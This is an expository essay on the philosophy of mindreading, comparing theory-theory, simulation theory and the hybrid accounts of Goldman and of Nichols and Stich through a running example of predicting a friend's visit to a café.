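# Mixed accounts of mindreading and the theory needed to correct for differences between minds

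## Folk psychology as theory or as simulation

Mindreading means attributing mental states to others and using them to predict or explain what they do. It is central to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. Bertrand Russell called such states propositional attitudes because each has a content that a that-clause can express, as in the belief that it is raining or the hope that the bus will come. Adults read minds all day, mostly successfully and without noticing. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about how they do it. According to theory-theory, mindreading draws on a stored, often tacit, body of information about how minds work. According to simulation theory, it mainly reuses one's own mental processes as a model of the other person's. Hybrid accounts hold that mindreading requires both simulation and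 stored information.

The disagreement also matters outside psychology. One well-known argument that there are no beliefs or desires starts from the premise that folk psychology is a theory. If people read minds by simulation, that premise looks false.

### One prediction, explained twice

Frank wants a beer. He is standing in front of Central Café and believes he can buy one there. His friend Maria, who knows all this, sees him from across the street and expects him to go in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) uses this case to illustrate simulation, but theory-theorists can explain Maria's prediction just as easily.

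On their explanation, Maria has stored a generalisation, the "law of the practical syllogism". If someone desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will secure it, then, other things being equal, they will decide on that action. She fills in Frank's desire and belief and infers his decision. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wrote out a law of this kind with variables. For any person x and propositions p and q, if x desires that p, believes that p will hold if q does, and can make q true, then x makes q true, unless x has a competing desire or a better way to bring about p. Maria's prediction follows if p is "Frank has a beer" and q is "Frank goes into the café".

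Maria could not recite this law, and no one taught it to her. Theory-theorists reply that the same is true of grammar. Speakers can tell at once whether a sentence of their language is well formed, and linguists explain this ability by rules that the speakers cannot state. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, gave an example of a generalisation that most people will accept immediately: someone at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. They doubted that the mind stores each such generalisation separately. There are far too many of them, yet the ones people can recognise are probably too few to explain everything that mindreaders can do. They thought it more likely that the mind stores a smaller set of abstract principles, most of which people cannot discover by introspection.

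Simulation theorists explain the prediction without any such principles. Their early accounts were sketchy about the machinery, and two critics, Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, drew the diagram that people still argue over. In ordinary life, a person's beliefs and desires enter a decision-making system, and the resulting decision passes to the systems that control movement. Suppose that Maria can cut the link between decision and movement, so that the decision-making system runs "off-line", and can feed it pretend inputs, an imagined belief and an imagined desire that match Frank's. She is not thirsty and she is on the wrong side of the street, but in pretence she wants a beer and stands at the café door. Her system processes these inputs as usual and produces a decision to go in, which she attributes to Frank rather than acting on it herself.

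This sequence contains no generalisation about what people do. The prediction will be correct if the pretend inputs are close to Frank's real states and Maria's decision-making system works much as his does.

Stich and Nichols compared theorising and simulating with two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can work it out from a textbook of aerodynamics, or put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. The comparison breaks down when the test is only imagined. An engineer who imagines the wind tunnel has no real model to observe, so learns nothing unless stored information about aeroplanes guides the imagining. A person who imagines another person is better placed, because they have a working human mind to use as a model.

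Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed the modern version of simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. Their views differ considerably. Gordon treats simulation as a skill of making decisions with pretend facts and values, Goldman treats the theory as a hypothesis in cognitive science, and Heal thinks it is an a priori truth that simulation plays a large part in understanding others. As Davies (1994) remarked, simulation theorists share an opposition to theory-theory. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) still argues against the idea that we understand others by using an implicit body of knowledge.

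Gordon's best-known argument for simulation is that it is more economical. Maria's thinking follows the same rules in pretence as it does otherwise, so she doesn't need a second, stored copy of those rules to think about other people. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, replied that simulation needs special machinery of its own to take the decision-making system off-line at the right moments and supply it with pretend inputs. They judged the two accounts roughly even, which seems fair if economy is the only consideration.

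A better test is whether ignorance about psychology affects Maria's predictions. If she consults stored information about minds, gaps and mistakes in that information should spoil her predictions. If she runs her own decision-making system, she doesn't use her opinions about how minds work, so her ignorance about psychology cannot affect the result. Stich and Nichols proposed this as a way to decide between the two accounts by experiment. It also shows the philosophical appeal of simulation, which is that false claims about minds cannot cause errors in a method that doesn't use them.

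### Two senses of "theory"

Whether Maria uses a theory depends partly on how broadly "theory" is defined. In a narrow sense, a theory contains laws and refers to theoretical entities, which are hidden things that explain what can be observed. Physics and chemistry are the usual models. Stich and Nichols prefer a broad sense, in which any internally stored body of information about a subject counts as a theory, including misinformation. Their examples are knowing how to cook and knowing what one's culture regards as polite. Few people would expect either to contain laws of nature, so if folk psychology turned out to resemble a good cook's knowledge, theory-theory would be true only in the broad sense. The broad sense also allows the information to take any format, whether sentences, rules or the connection strengths of a neural network.

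Stich and Nichols chose the broad sense of "theory" because showing that folk psychology has no laws would not show that people simulate. Simulation theorists often point out that nobody has managed to state such laws without vagueness or error. Even if there are none, Maria might still rely on rules of thumb and remembered cases, and then she would not be a pure simulator. To support simulation by denying theory-theory, one has to deny that she uses any stored information about minds.

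A mind could have a "theory" of other people, in the broad sense, that contains no claims and so cannot be false. Stich and Ravenscroft borrowed from Jerry Fodor the picture of a little man in the head who looks things up in books. Some books might contain statements, while others might contain only instructions, such as how to tie a shoelace, which can work well or badly but cannot be true or false. The book on other people might contain only instructions.

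"Theory" therefore has three senses here. Simulation theorists use the broad sense when they say that mindreading needs no theory. Churchland's argument against beliefs and desires depends on the narrow sense, which involves laws and theoretical entities. The correcting theory falls between the two. It is the information about how a target differs from the simulator, used to guide a correction, and it is a theory in the broad sense with the added condition that it can be true or false. If Maria believes that Frank gave up drinking last month, she has a small correcting theory but no new law of psychology, and her being wrong about the drinking would have no bearing on whether beliefs exist.

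### Churchland's argument

Churchland defended eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, the view that folk psychology is a false theory and that the beliefs and desires it posits do not exist. His argument has roughly these steps.

1. **Folk psychology is an empirical theory in the narrow sense.** "Belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms, and they get their meaning from laws that connect mental states with circumstances, with behaviour and with one another.
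2. An empirical theory can be false at the root, and when a better theory displaces it, its theoretical entities go with it.
3. By the standards for judging theories, folk psychology does badly.
4. So folk psychology is probably false at the root, and a completed neuroscience will displace it instead of preserving its categories.
5. So there are no beliefs or desires.

Everything rests on the first premise, and Churchland gave it several supports. Explanations and predictions presuppose laws, he argued, at least rough ones, and people explain and predict one another constantly. He also pointed to a parallel with physics. A law of motion relates mass, force and acceleration by exploiting relations among numbers: a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The laws of folk psychology relate attitudes by exploiting relations among propositions. Someone who believes that p, and believes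 that if p then q, will barring confusion come to believe that q. To Churchland the likeness was so plain that he wondered why philosophers had taken until the later twentieth century to see it. (Wilfrid Sellars had prepared the ground in 1956 with a fable in which a genius named Jones invents talk of inner thoughts to explain what his neighbours do, and then teaches them to apply it to themselves.)

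The premise also offered a solution to the old problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds. On Churchland's view, "Frank wants a beer" is a hypothesis, and Maria is justified in believing it, as with any other hypothesis, if it explains and predicts better than its rivals. She doesn't need to reason from her own case. Churchland added that a Martian whose psychology was very unlike ours could apply the theory to us and be justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to us. A theory of minds can be applied to minds unlike its owner's, which off-line simulation can't do without help.

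Churchland offered three kinds of evidence for the third premise. First, folk psychology does not explain mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the function of sleep, the speed of memory, or the ability to catch a fly ball on the run. Learning troubled him most. Folk psychology treats it as storing and handling propositional attitudes, but infants have to learn how to do that, and they can hardly use the skill to acquire it. Second, folk psychology has historically lost ground. People once explained the wind and the sea by anger and jealousy, but now explain only humans and the higher animals this way, and scarcely better than Sophocles did. Third, he expected folk psychology to fit poorly with evolutionary theory, biology and neuroscience.

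Churchland granted that explanatory failures on this scale do not yet show folk psychology to be false, only that it is superficial and that its falsity is a real possibility. The fourth step is therefore closer to a forecast than a refutation. Stich and Ravenscroft found the later steps unclear as well, since writers on both sides tend to move from the theory being false to beliefs not existing with little explicit argument. But a critic who contests those steps has already agreed to judge folk psychology as a theory, and simulation offered a way to reject that assumption from the start.

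### How simulation seemed to block it

If no theory underlies the everyday practice of explaining people, then the practice cannot rest on a radically false theory. Gordon and Goldman both drew this conclusion, and Stich and Nichols, who thought simulation theory mistaken, agreed in 1992 that if it were right it would pull "the rug out from under the eliminativists". (Stich later withdrew the concession: with Ravenscroft he argued that simulation removes only a theory inside the head, and leaves standing whatever theory one could build from the platitudes that people accept.)

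Frank's case shows how the protection should work. Maria holds that he wants a beer and that he believes the café sells it. Either claim could be false, and if he walks past the door, she may decide that he wanted coffee. But these claims are only about Frank on one afternoon. She can give them up without revising any general view of the mind, because she didn't use one to reach them. She relied on a decision produced by her own decision-making system, much as an engineer relies on a reading from a wind tunnel.

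Two gaps in the simulation account were visible early on. The first premise of Churchland's argument makes two claims, one about how people predict one another and one about what "belief" and "desire" mean. Off-line simulation addresses the first claim. Goldman admitted that his account was unpromising on the second, since a simulator must understand what it is to believe something before attributing a belief to anyone. Gordon was more hopeful. He suggested that to say Smith believes that Dewey won the election is to start a simulation of Smith and assert within it that Dewey won. Stich and Nichols were not sure they understood the proposal. The other gap, raised by Fodor, is that practical reasoning may itself use a tacit theory of decision. If it does, Maria uses a theory whenever she makes a decision, whether real or pretended.

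Daniel Dennett raised a broader objection. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his knowledge of physics has to supply the answer. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that human beings, unlike bridges, are relevantly similar to us, so we can simulate them by letting our own processes run. Frank Jackson then objected that the simulator must at least assume this similarity, and that the assumption is a piece of theory. The encyclopedia records a reply to Jackson. Salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, but its dissolving doesn't depend on any knowledge of chemistry. In the same way, simulation can depend on a similarity that the simulator never thinks about.

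That answer works only to the extent that simulator and target are similar. When they differ, something has to detect the difference and adjust the simulation, and the likeness between human beings cannot do that. Simulation theorists have always allowed for such adjustments. Gordon's description of the skill includes adjusting the pretend facts and values for relevant differences between simulator and target. The encyclopedia gives the example of predicting an acquaintance's vote when one candidate seems the obvious choice to oneself. One may have to recall how the acquaintance talks, dresses and eats, get into that character as an actor would, and keep one's own preferences out of the simulation, a step philosophers call quarantine.

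Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, showed how quickly predicting another person's behaviour comes to require information about them. A motorist sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead. She decides what she would do in the driver's place and predicts that he will brake. Even here she has to include the deer, which he can see, and leave out her own car, which he may not have noticed behind him. If he is known to hate deer more than he loves his car, she has to replace her wish to avoid a collision with a wish for one. Similarly, doing the sum oneself is only a start when predicting what someone with eccentric arithmetic will get for 120 × 13. Morton conjectured that people carry a kind of how-to manual for such cases, made up of rough generalisations, stray facts and tricks that work for a single acquaintance. Part of it may be know-how, which cannot be false, but much of it is information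 that could be wrong, such as the belief that the driver hates deer.

Goldman on one side of the debate, and Nichols and Stich on the other, later built hybrid accounts that allow for this sort of information. Pure simulation seemed to protect beliefs and desires from Churchland's eliminativism because it relied on nothing that could be false. If simulation needs to be corrected with information that can be false, it is unclear how much of that protection remains.

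## Two mixed accounts of how minds are read

The two fullest hybrid accounts came from opposite sides of the dispute. *The triumph of a reasonable man*, an essay on Stich's work, describes how he had mostly defended theory-theory and doubted simulation. In *Mindreading*, however, Nichols and Stich (2003) gave simulation a substantial role in a model where some parts simulate, some draw on stored information and some do neither. In *Simulating Minds*, Goldman (2006) refined the simulation theory he had held since 1989 and accepted theory as a supplement.

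Both accounts are easiest to follow when the mindreader knows something the target does not. Suppose Frank is outside Central Café again and wants a beer, but this time the café ran out at noon. Maria knows this because she read a notice on the counter when she went in for coffee. Frank has not been inside. Maria should still predict that he will go in, and to explain why, she has to attribute to him a belief she knows is false.

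### Goldman's low-level simulation

Goldman wanted one definition of simulation to cover both wincing at someone's injury and working out a chess opponent's next move. On his definition, one mental process simulates another if it resembles the other in significant respects and, in doing so, fulfils one of its own functions. The condition about functions gives simulation a direction. Picturing a banana simulates seeing one, but not the reverse, because it is a function of mental images to resemble visual experiences.

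The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that this definition counts some uses of theory as simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with Rosanna, an imaginary super-reasoner who produces a visual image by calculating from her detailed knowledge of vision. The image resembles a visual experience, as the definition requires, but Rosanna produced it entirely from stored information. Hurley concluded that simulation is the reuse of a mechanism. Goldman replied that reuse is not enough either, since someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge reuses their visual system without simulating a person looking at a banana. The encyclopedia settles on requiring both resemblance and reuse. Of the two conditions, reuse is the one that bears on whether mindreading needs a theory, because it rules out cases like Rosanna's.

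Goldman divided simulation-based mindreading into two levels. *Drawing the boundary between low-level and high-level mindreading* (De Vignemont, 2009) quotes his book's description of low-level mindreading as "comparatively simple, primitive, automatic, and largely below the level of consciousness". The main mechanism of low-level mindreading is mirroring, which neuroscientists discovered by accident. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma was recording single neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques. Some of the neurons that fired when a monkey grasped an object also fired between trials, when the monkey merely watched an experimenter pick things up. Goldman defines a mirror mechanism as one that is active both when a person undergoes a mental event and when they perceive a sign that someone else is undergoing an event of the same type. Mirroring is the mechanism's activity in the second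 case.

Disgust is the standard human example. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Wicker and colleagues showed participants videos of disgusted faces and then had them inhale foul odours. The left anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep in the side of the brain, responded preferentially to both. Simulation theorists infer that a system for reacting to spoiled food and germs came to be used for recognising disgust in others as well. Suppose that on another day Frank gets his beer, takes a sip and grimaces. Maria's own disgust system responds automatically, usually without her noticing. She needs no beliefs about what disgust is or what causes it, so false beliefs about it could not distort the response.

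The imaging result shows that seeing and feeling disgust share a brain area, but not that people use that area to recognise disgust in a face. Critics of mirroring have pressed this point hardest about actions, where the mirror response might follow the understanding of an action instead of producing it. Brain damage provides stronger evidence. Huntington's disease damages the disgust mirror mechanism, among much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports work by Luca Barlassina according to which people with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still tell from other visual cues that someone is disgusted. When the mechanism is damaged, knowledge about disgust therefore seems to be enough to recognise it from other cues but not from a face alone. Barlassina proposed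 a hybrid account of disgust for this reason.

### High-level simulation and its three stages

High-level mindreading has at least one of three features: it concerns relatively complex states such as propositional attitudes, it is partly under voluntary control, or it is to some degree conscious. Maria's café prediction has all three. Goldman gave the leading role in high-level mindreading to what he called enactment imagination, which starts and guides the process and recruits other systems as needed.

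The evidence that imagination reuses other systems is strong for vision. For instance, patients with left neglect, who do not perceive the left half of a scene, also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. The evidence for beliefs is more indirect. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France and believes that people in France speak French can go on to imagine that people in Rome speak French. Imagined beliefs support the same inferences as real ones. One explanation is that a single mechanism handles both, and evolution is more likely to have reused an existing mechanism than to have produced a second. But direct evidence is scarce, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Tooming (2015), in *Without pretense*, doubts that the experiments call for pretend beliefs at all. The case for reuse is therefore weakest for the propositional attitudes, the states whose existence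 Churchland denied.

Goldman's procedure has three stages, each causing the next: simulation, introspection and judgement. In the first, Maria imagines wanting a beer and believing that the café has some. She has to quarantine what she read on the counter, keeping it out of the simulation. Her decision-making system, running off-line, then produces a pretend decision to go in.

In the second stage she introspects this pretend decision and classifies it as a decision. By introspection Goldman meant a mechanism, something like an inner sense, that takes a state's neural properties as input and outputs the state's type. He had a separate account of how the mindreader gets the state's content, in this case going into the café. Schlosser (2008), in his *Review of "Simulating Minds"*, wondered why the mechanism should respond to which cells are active, given that states of the same type might have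 a different physical structure in another individual or species.

In the third stage Maria judges that Frank will decide to go in. For Goldman, only this judgement is mindreading, and the earlier stages are its causes. Goldman and Shanton (2010) argued more generally in *The Case for Simulation Theory* that a mindreading process always ends in a belief about a mental state. On this view, Maria reads Frank's grimace when she judges that he is disgusted, not when her insula responds to it.

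The introspective stage is the most disputed. Gordon rejects it because he thinks one can imagine being Frank and settle what Frank believes by asking how things stand in Frank's world, without inspecting one's own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. If people read other minds through introspection, introspection should appear before mindreading, both in children and in evolution, and some people should be able to introspect normally but not read other minds. Carruthers argued that the evidence supports neither prediction.

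The move from the second stage to the third may also seem to need a theory. Maria has found a decision in herself, and she needs some reason to attribute it to Frank. Deonna takes this to be the real issue between simulation and theory. If a psychological theory justifies the step from imagining oneself in someone's situation to attributing a state to them, the account is a hybrid, however much simulation came before. Goldman could answer that he was describing how people arrive at their judgements, and that Maria can project the decision onto Frank without using any premise about their likeness. That seems right about what causes her judgement, but if someone asked her to defend it, she would probably have to say something about how she and Frank are alike.

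### What Goldman leaves to theory

Schlosser reads Goldman as asking whether simulation plays a significant and irreducible role, rather than which of the two theories is true. Goldman held that people often read minds by simulation, and that some of these readings may need supplementing with theory and others certainly do. He thought it was too early to say precisely how often people simulate. Without a precise answer, the account is hard to test by counting cases, since any reading that turns out to rely on theory could be one of the exceptions it allows. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft suggested instead looking at what people can no longer do when they lose the capacity to simulate, as the research on Huntington's disease does for disgust.

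Theory can do three jobs in Goldman's hybrid. It can do the whole of a reading. If Maria knows that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, she can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. (Currie and Ravenscroft gave this example. The encyclopedia adds that such rules have exceptions, and that Maria may recognise an exception by putting herself in Jimmy's place.)

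Theory can also help to supply the pretend inputs. Goldman and Shanton accepted a critic's point that theory-theory and simulation theory can give the same account of where the inputs come from, but replied that the dispute is about the mechanism that processes them. This is a large concession, because Maria could have worked out Frank's desire and false belief entirely from stored generalisations, and her reading would still count as a simulation provided that her own decision-making system did the rest. Schlosser inferred that theory may be more fundamental than Goldman acknowledged, because a theorist can start from what Frank does and where he is, whereas a high-level simulator starts with mental states already attributed to him.

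The remaining job is correction, which Goldman and Shanton illustrate with people predicting their own feelings. In the process Daniel Gilbert and colleagues described, people imagine a future event, react to what they imagine, and then adjust that reaction to allow for when the event will happen. Goldman and Shanton thought that the adjustment "might well use rules", and that people also have a simpler and probably older method that leaves it out. Weekend shoppers who have just eaten a big meal generally underestimate how much they will want to eat next week, as one would expect if they imagined the food while full and adjusted too little. A shopper who does adjust needs some idea of how appetite changes, and that idea could be wrong. It would be a correcting theory, even though the shopper is only predicting their own appetite a week later.

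Goldman and Shanton called simulation the default method, meaning the most basic and spontaneous one. In the café, Maria would start by simulating and use theory where she had to. This explains the division between the two methods, but it also means that theory is needed most when the target is least like the simulator.

### Knowledge inside mirroring

Mirroring is the one part of Goldman's hybrid account that looks entirely safe from false theories. De Vignemont doubted that mirroring is as separate from the rest of the mind as Goldman claimed, and she found none of his criteria sufficient to divide the low level from the high level. Goldman classed motor imagery as high-level because it is conscious and voluntary, yet it activates much the same brain areas as watching an action does. Mirroring can also be conscious, since some people feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone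 else touched.

Her main argument was that mirroring is not fully automatic. An automatic process should be immune to interference, just as people cannot help reading a printed word even when asked only to name the colour of its ink. Other factors can reduce or prevent mirrored pain, however. In an experiment by Singer and colleagues, participants played a money game and later saw an unfair player in pain. The women's pain network still responded, but the men's did not. Cheng and colleagues found no such response in medical practitioners who watched painful procedures. In a study by Lamm and colleagues, participants responded less when they knew the pain was part of a useful treatment.

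These findings can be explained in two ways. The mirror response may occur automatically and then be suppressed by knowledge, in which case Goldman can still hold that low-level mindreading is automatic. Or the observer may appraise the situation first, so that knowledge helps determine whether the response occurs at all. De Vignemont said that the imaging studies of the time could not distinguish between these explanations. She concluded that the two levels form a continuum, along which mindreading can be more or less automatic, conscious, informative and reliable.

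Most of this evidence concerns how strongly people respond to pain, not what they attribute to others. The practitioners believed that their patients were in pain although their own pain networks showed little activity. People can also believe that treatment is useful, or that a man cheated at a game, without having a theory of how minds work. Another of De Vignemont's examples is stronger evidence against a level free of theory. Iacoboni and colleagues showed participants a hand grasping a cup, either in a scene set before tea, which suggested an intention to drink, or in one set after tea, which suggested an intention to clean up. The mirror system responded differently to the two scenes. If that difference helps people recognise the intention, then the response probably draws on what they know about why people pick up a cup at each point in a meal, and such information can be wrong about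 a particular household.

De Vignemont's examples also show how mirroring can fail even when no false theory is involved. Many autistic people, and some others, have alexithymia, a difficulty in feeling or identifying their own emotions. Silani and colleagues found no response in the pain network when alexithymic participants saw someone hurt. A mechanism that uses the observer's own feelings as its model can't work when the observer lacks those feelings. Such an observer might still use information to learn that the other person is in pain, as the practitioners presumably do.

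### The Nichols and Stich model

Nichols and Stich asked which mechanisms a mindreader needs and considered each separately, rather than starting from one favoured method and adding to it. Carruthers, who reviewed their book and admired most of it, lists the mechanisms, and Maria's reading of Frank can illustrate them in order.

The model begins with a mechanism that detects what other people perceive, which may require tracing their line of sight. Frank cannot see the counter from where he is standing, so Maria's mechanism registers that he has not seen the notice. The stored information it uses might resemble the "law of sight" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a typical principle of folk psychology. According to this law, someone who looks at an object in front of them will see it, other things being equal, if their eyes are working and conditions are good.

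Another mechanism detects desires. Frank may have told Maria that he was thirsty, or she may have seen him look longingly at the beer sign. In either case she has to work out what he wants from what he says or does, and if her information about how the two are connected is wrong, she could attribute the wrong desire to him.

The model also includes a mechanism for detecting other people's beliefs, but only those that differ from the mindreader's own. Maria believes that the café has no beer, but Frank has not seen the notice, so he presumably believes that it does. Psychologists test this step in children with the story of Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one, and the children have to say where Maxi will look. Most people over the age of four or five choose the blue cupboard. Apperly (2025) points out that Maxi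 could reasonably expect the chocolate to be elsewhere. He might know that his mother likes to keep food in the green cupboard, or have agreed with her beforehand that she would move it. The question has one correct answer only because of how the story is set up. Maria's situation has no such setup, and Frank might have heard from a friend that the café has no beer. When she infers what he believes from what he has not seen, she is assuming that nobody has told him.

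Frank has many other beliefs that bear on his decision, such as that the door opens, that cafés accept money, and that beer is wet. In the model, Maria attributes her own beliefs to him by default rather than detecting each of his, and the detection mechanism handles the exceptions. Nichols and Stich are very close here to the simulation theorists, who also hold that people automatically attribute their own current states to others until they notice a relevant difference. The default is also hard to class as either theory or simulation, because it uses no information about how minds work and runs no process off-line. Nichols and Stich said that some important processes in mindreading fit neither category, and default attribution is a natural candidate.

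In this model, the mindreader assembles the world as Frank sees it in the Possible Worlds Box, a mental workspace for suppositions that is separate from the stores of beliefs and desires. Nichols and Stich introduced the box to explain pretend play. A child who pretends to have a tea party with a teddy bear places that supposition in the box, then builds on it by inference and by adding new suppositions, such as that a donkey joins them. The mechanism that normally removes old beliefs when they conflict with new ones also keeps beliefs that conflict with the pretence out of the box. Nichols and Stich speculated that the box first evolved for hypothetical reasoning of every kind, including planning, and was later used for pretence.

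In Maria's case, the box contains the supposition that the café has beer. Her belief that the barrels are empty conflicts with this supposition, so the updating mechanism leaves that belief out but keeps her beliefs about doors and money. The mechanism that normally revises her beliefs therefore also carries out part of the quarantine.

Maria then uses her own inference mechanism to work out what else Frank might believe, for example that he will be drinking within a few minutes. She uses her own planning mechanism to work out what a person in that world would do to get a beer, which is to go in. This is simulation in the ordinary sense, since she also uses these mechanisms for herself. Unlike in Goldman's model, though, she need not pretend to want a beer, because the box holds suppositions and the planning mechanism needs only Frank's goal as input.

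The last component, the mindreading coordinator, manages the exchanges between the others. It has to combine Frank's goal with the contents of the box, run the planning mechanism, and use the resulting plan to predict what Frank will do. The account has no equivalent of Goldman's introspective stage, because Nichols and Stich thought people know their own minds through an entirely independent set of mechanisms. Carruthers thought some of these mechanisms were unnecessary. He argued that a mechanism that detects what others perceive already receives the mindreader's own perceptions as input, so it could easily report those as well.

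### Reasons for dividing the work this way

Nichols and Stich argued for mixing methods on the grounds that no single method explains all the data. They compared their model with accounts that use only theory, only an innate module, only simulation or only an assumption of rationality, and argued that theirs better explained the combined evidence from common sense, child development, experiments and disorders. Carruthers found the result very plausible. A mixed model has an advantage in this comparison, because it can assign each awkward finding to whichever part suits it. So its defenders need independent reasons for giving one task to simulation and another to stored information.

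One reason to explain the prediction of inferences and plans by simulation is that, as Gordon claimed, simulation is economical. The saving would be large here, because a person can draw conclusions from almost any set of premises and can usually predict what someone else would conclude from them. This reason does not apply to detection. Maria cannot use her planning mechanism to find out what Frank wants or sees, because the mechanism needs that information as input, and she has to get it from his eyes, his face and his words.

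Errors provide another reason, by the test of ignorance that Stich and Nichols proposed in 1992. When people regularly predict that others will behave in ways they would not behave themselves, stored misinformation is a likely cause. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, compares this with people's naive physics. A naive psychology would err as naive physics does, which works well enough for falling apples and swerving bicycles but produces robust and systematic errors where it departs from how the world works.

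However, regular errors are not always evidence of a theory. Goldman and Shanton describe an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues in which volunteers took a short geography quiz and could have either the answers or a candy bar. People who chose before the quiz preferred the candy bar, and people who chose after it preferred the answers. Another group, asked to predict what they would choose at each point, expected to take the candy bar both times. They may have had a false theory about curiosity, or they may equally have imagined the situation while not yet curious and reported what they felt. A simulation with the wrong inputs also produces regular errors. To distinguish the two explanations, one has to ask whether the error resembles the predictor's own current state or a general opinion about people.

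Children's development can also be explained both ways. Many young three-year-olds can correctly judge whether someone who has seen a thing will know about it, but they still fail the spoken version of Maxi's test. If one mechanism detects perceptions and another detects discrepant beliefs, it is not surprising that the first develops sooner. Goldman and Shanton instead attribute the failure to weak inhibitory control, saying that three-year-olds cannot hold back their own knowledge of where the chocolate is.

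The two accounts conflict most directly over perception. Meltzoff and Brooks found that infants who had worn a blindfold were less likely than other infants to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. On Goldman and Shanton's account, these infants simulated the adult's view as blocked. But they might have learned that blindfolds stop people seeing and applied this to the adult, which would be closer to what a detection mechanism does. Goldman and Shanton admit that the evidence does not show which explanation is right. They prefer simulation because it spares the infant from translating information learned in action into a form that perception can use. This argument is stronger for their other case, in which infants who have practised reaching a goal attribute such goals to others, because what the infants learned from the blindfold was already about seeing.

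### Where theory enters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the Nichols and Stich model as mainly theory with simulation added, and Goldman's as mainly simulation with theory added. In the café example, the two are closer than these labels suggest. On both accounts, Maria's own mechanisms get her from Frank's beliefs and goal to his decision without guidance from a theory of decision-making. On both, she may also need information that could be false in order to find out what he wants and where his beliefs differ from hers.

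The accounts differ in how general that information has to be. Goldman requires only that the inputs come from somewhere, and much of what Maria needs could be about Frank alone, such as the fact that he has not been inside. Nichols and Stich's detection mechanisms have to work on strangers, so they need general information about how looking leads to seeing and how behaviour reveals desire. Such general claims are closer to the folk-psychological laws that Churchland thought could be false. Some may also be built into a module, in which case a mindreader could keep using a false claim without ever having the chance to revise it.

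| Step in Maria's reading | Goldman | Nichols and Stich |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what Frank can see | Simulation of his view, though theory could also supply the answer | Theory, in the mechanism that detects perceptions |
| Finding out what he wants | Theory may supply the pretend desire | Theory, in the mechanism that detects desires |
| Finding where his beliefs differ from hers | Theory may supply the pretend belief | Theory, in the mechanism that detects discrepant beliefs |
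| Filling in the rest of his beliefs | No theory: her own beliefs by default | No theory: her own beliefs by default |
| Getting from his beliefs and goal to a decision | No theory: her decision-making system, off-line | No theory: her inference and planning mechanisms, working on the Possible Worlds Box |
| Classifying the result as a decision | No theory: introspection | No introspective step |
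| Attributing the decision to Frank | No theory, unless one is needed to license the step | Coordinator; theory only if it uses information about minds |
| Correcting for ways in which Frank differs | Theory may change the inputs, or adjust the output by rules | Theory changes the inputs, through the detection mechanisms |

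## Choosing the beliefs and desires to pretend

The café example took Frank's desire for a beer and his belief about the café as given. In ordinary life, Maria has to work out what he wants and believes before she can simulate his decision. If she gets this wrong, her decision-making system can work faultlessly and still produce a decision that Frank will not make. This also complicates tests of simulation theory, because a simulation theorist can always blame the inputs when people fail to predict what someone does.

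### Where pretend inputs come from

The easiest method is to project one's own state onto the other person. Stich and Nichols gave the example of predicting whom a Rutgers colleague would name as president of their university. They would recall who they thought it was and expect the colleague to give the same name. The psychologist Paul Harris had earlier suggested this method, using an example from grammar. People predict very accurately which sentences other English speakers will judge ungrammatical, probably by reading each sentence and noticing how it sounds. It would be strange if they also stored a second grammar that described other people's judgements. Stich and Nichols doubted off-line simulation but readily accepted Harris's proposal, because it concerns only how a predictor finds out what someone believes, not how the predictor then works out what that person will do.

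Projection, like the default attribution in both hybrid accounts, needs no information about how minds work. But people don't project every belief onto everyone. Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, expected Bill Clinton to name the same capital of California as they would, because they supposed he knew at least as much about state capitals as they did. That supposition is about Clinton, and it could be false. Projection can also fail without any false supposition, when the projector is unusual and doesn't know it. Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, describe a study in which Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large "REPENT" sign. Those who agreed estimated that 60 per cent of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 27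 per cent. At least one group was badly wrong, and projection alone could have caused the error.

Another method is to put oneself in the target's situation, which Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, pointed out people can do literally or in pretence. For example, an Ames room is a distorted room that looks normal through a peephole but makes the things inside look the wrong size. To predict whether a dog in the room will look bigger than a man to someone else, one can look through the peephole oneself. To predict what a colleague will get for 123 + 456 + 789, one can do the sum, and to predict how a drug will affect him, one can take it. Stich and Nichols called the literal method actual-situation simulation and thought it obvious that people sometimes use it.

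People usually can't put themselves in the target's actual situation. For example, they won't burn down their own house to find out how Martha will react to losing hers. The situation also includes the target's beliefs and desires, which people can't adopt at will. Stich and Nichols imagined a man who believes that ginseng increases sexual potency because his herbalist has just told him so. To share his situation, a person would have to believe the herbalist, and a visit to the herbalist might not convince them. So people have to pretend to be in the target's situation, including having the target's beliefs and desires.

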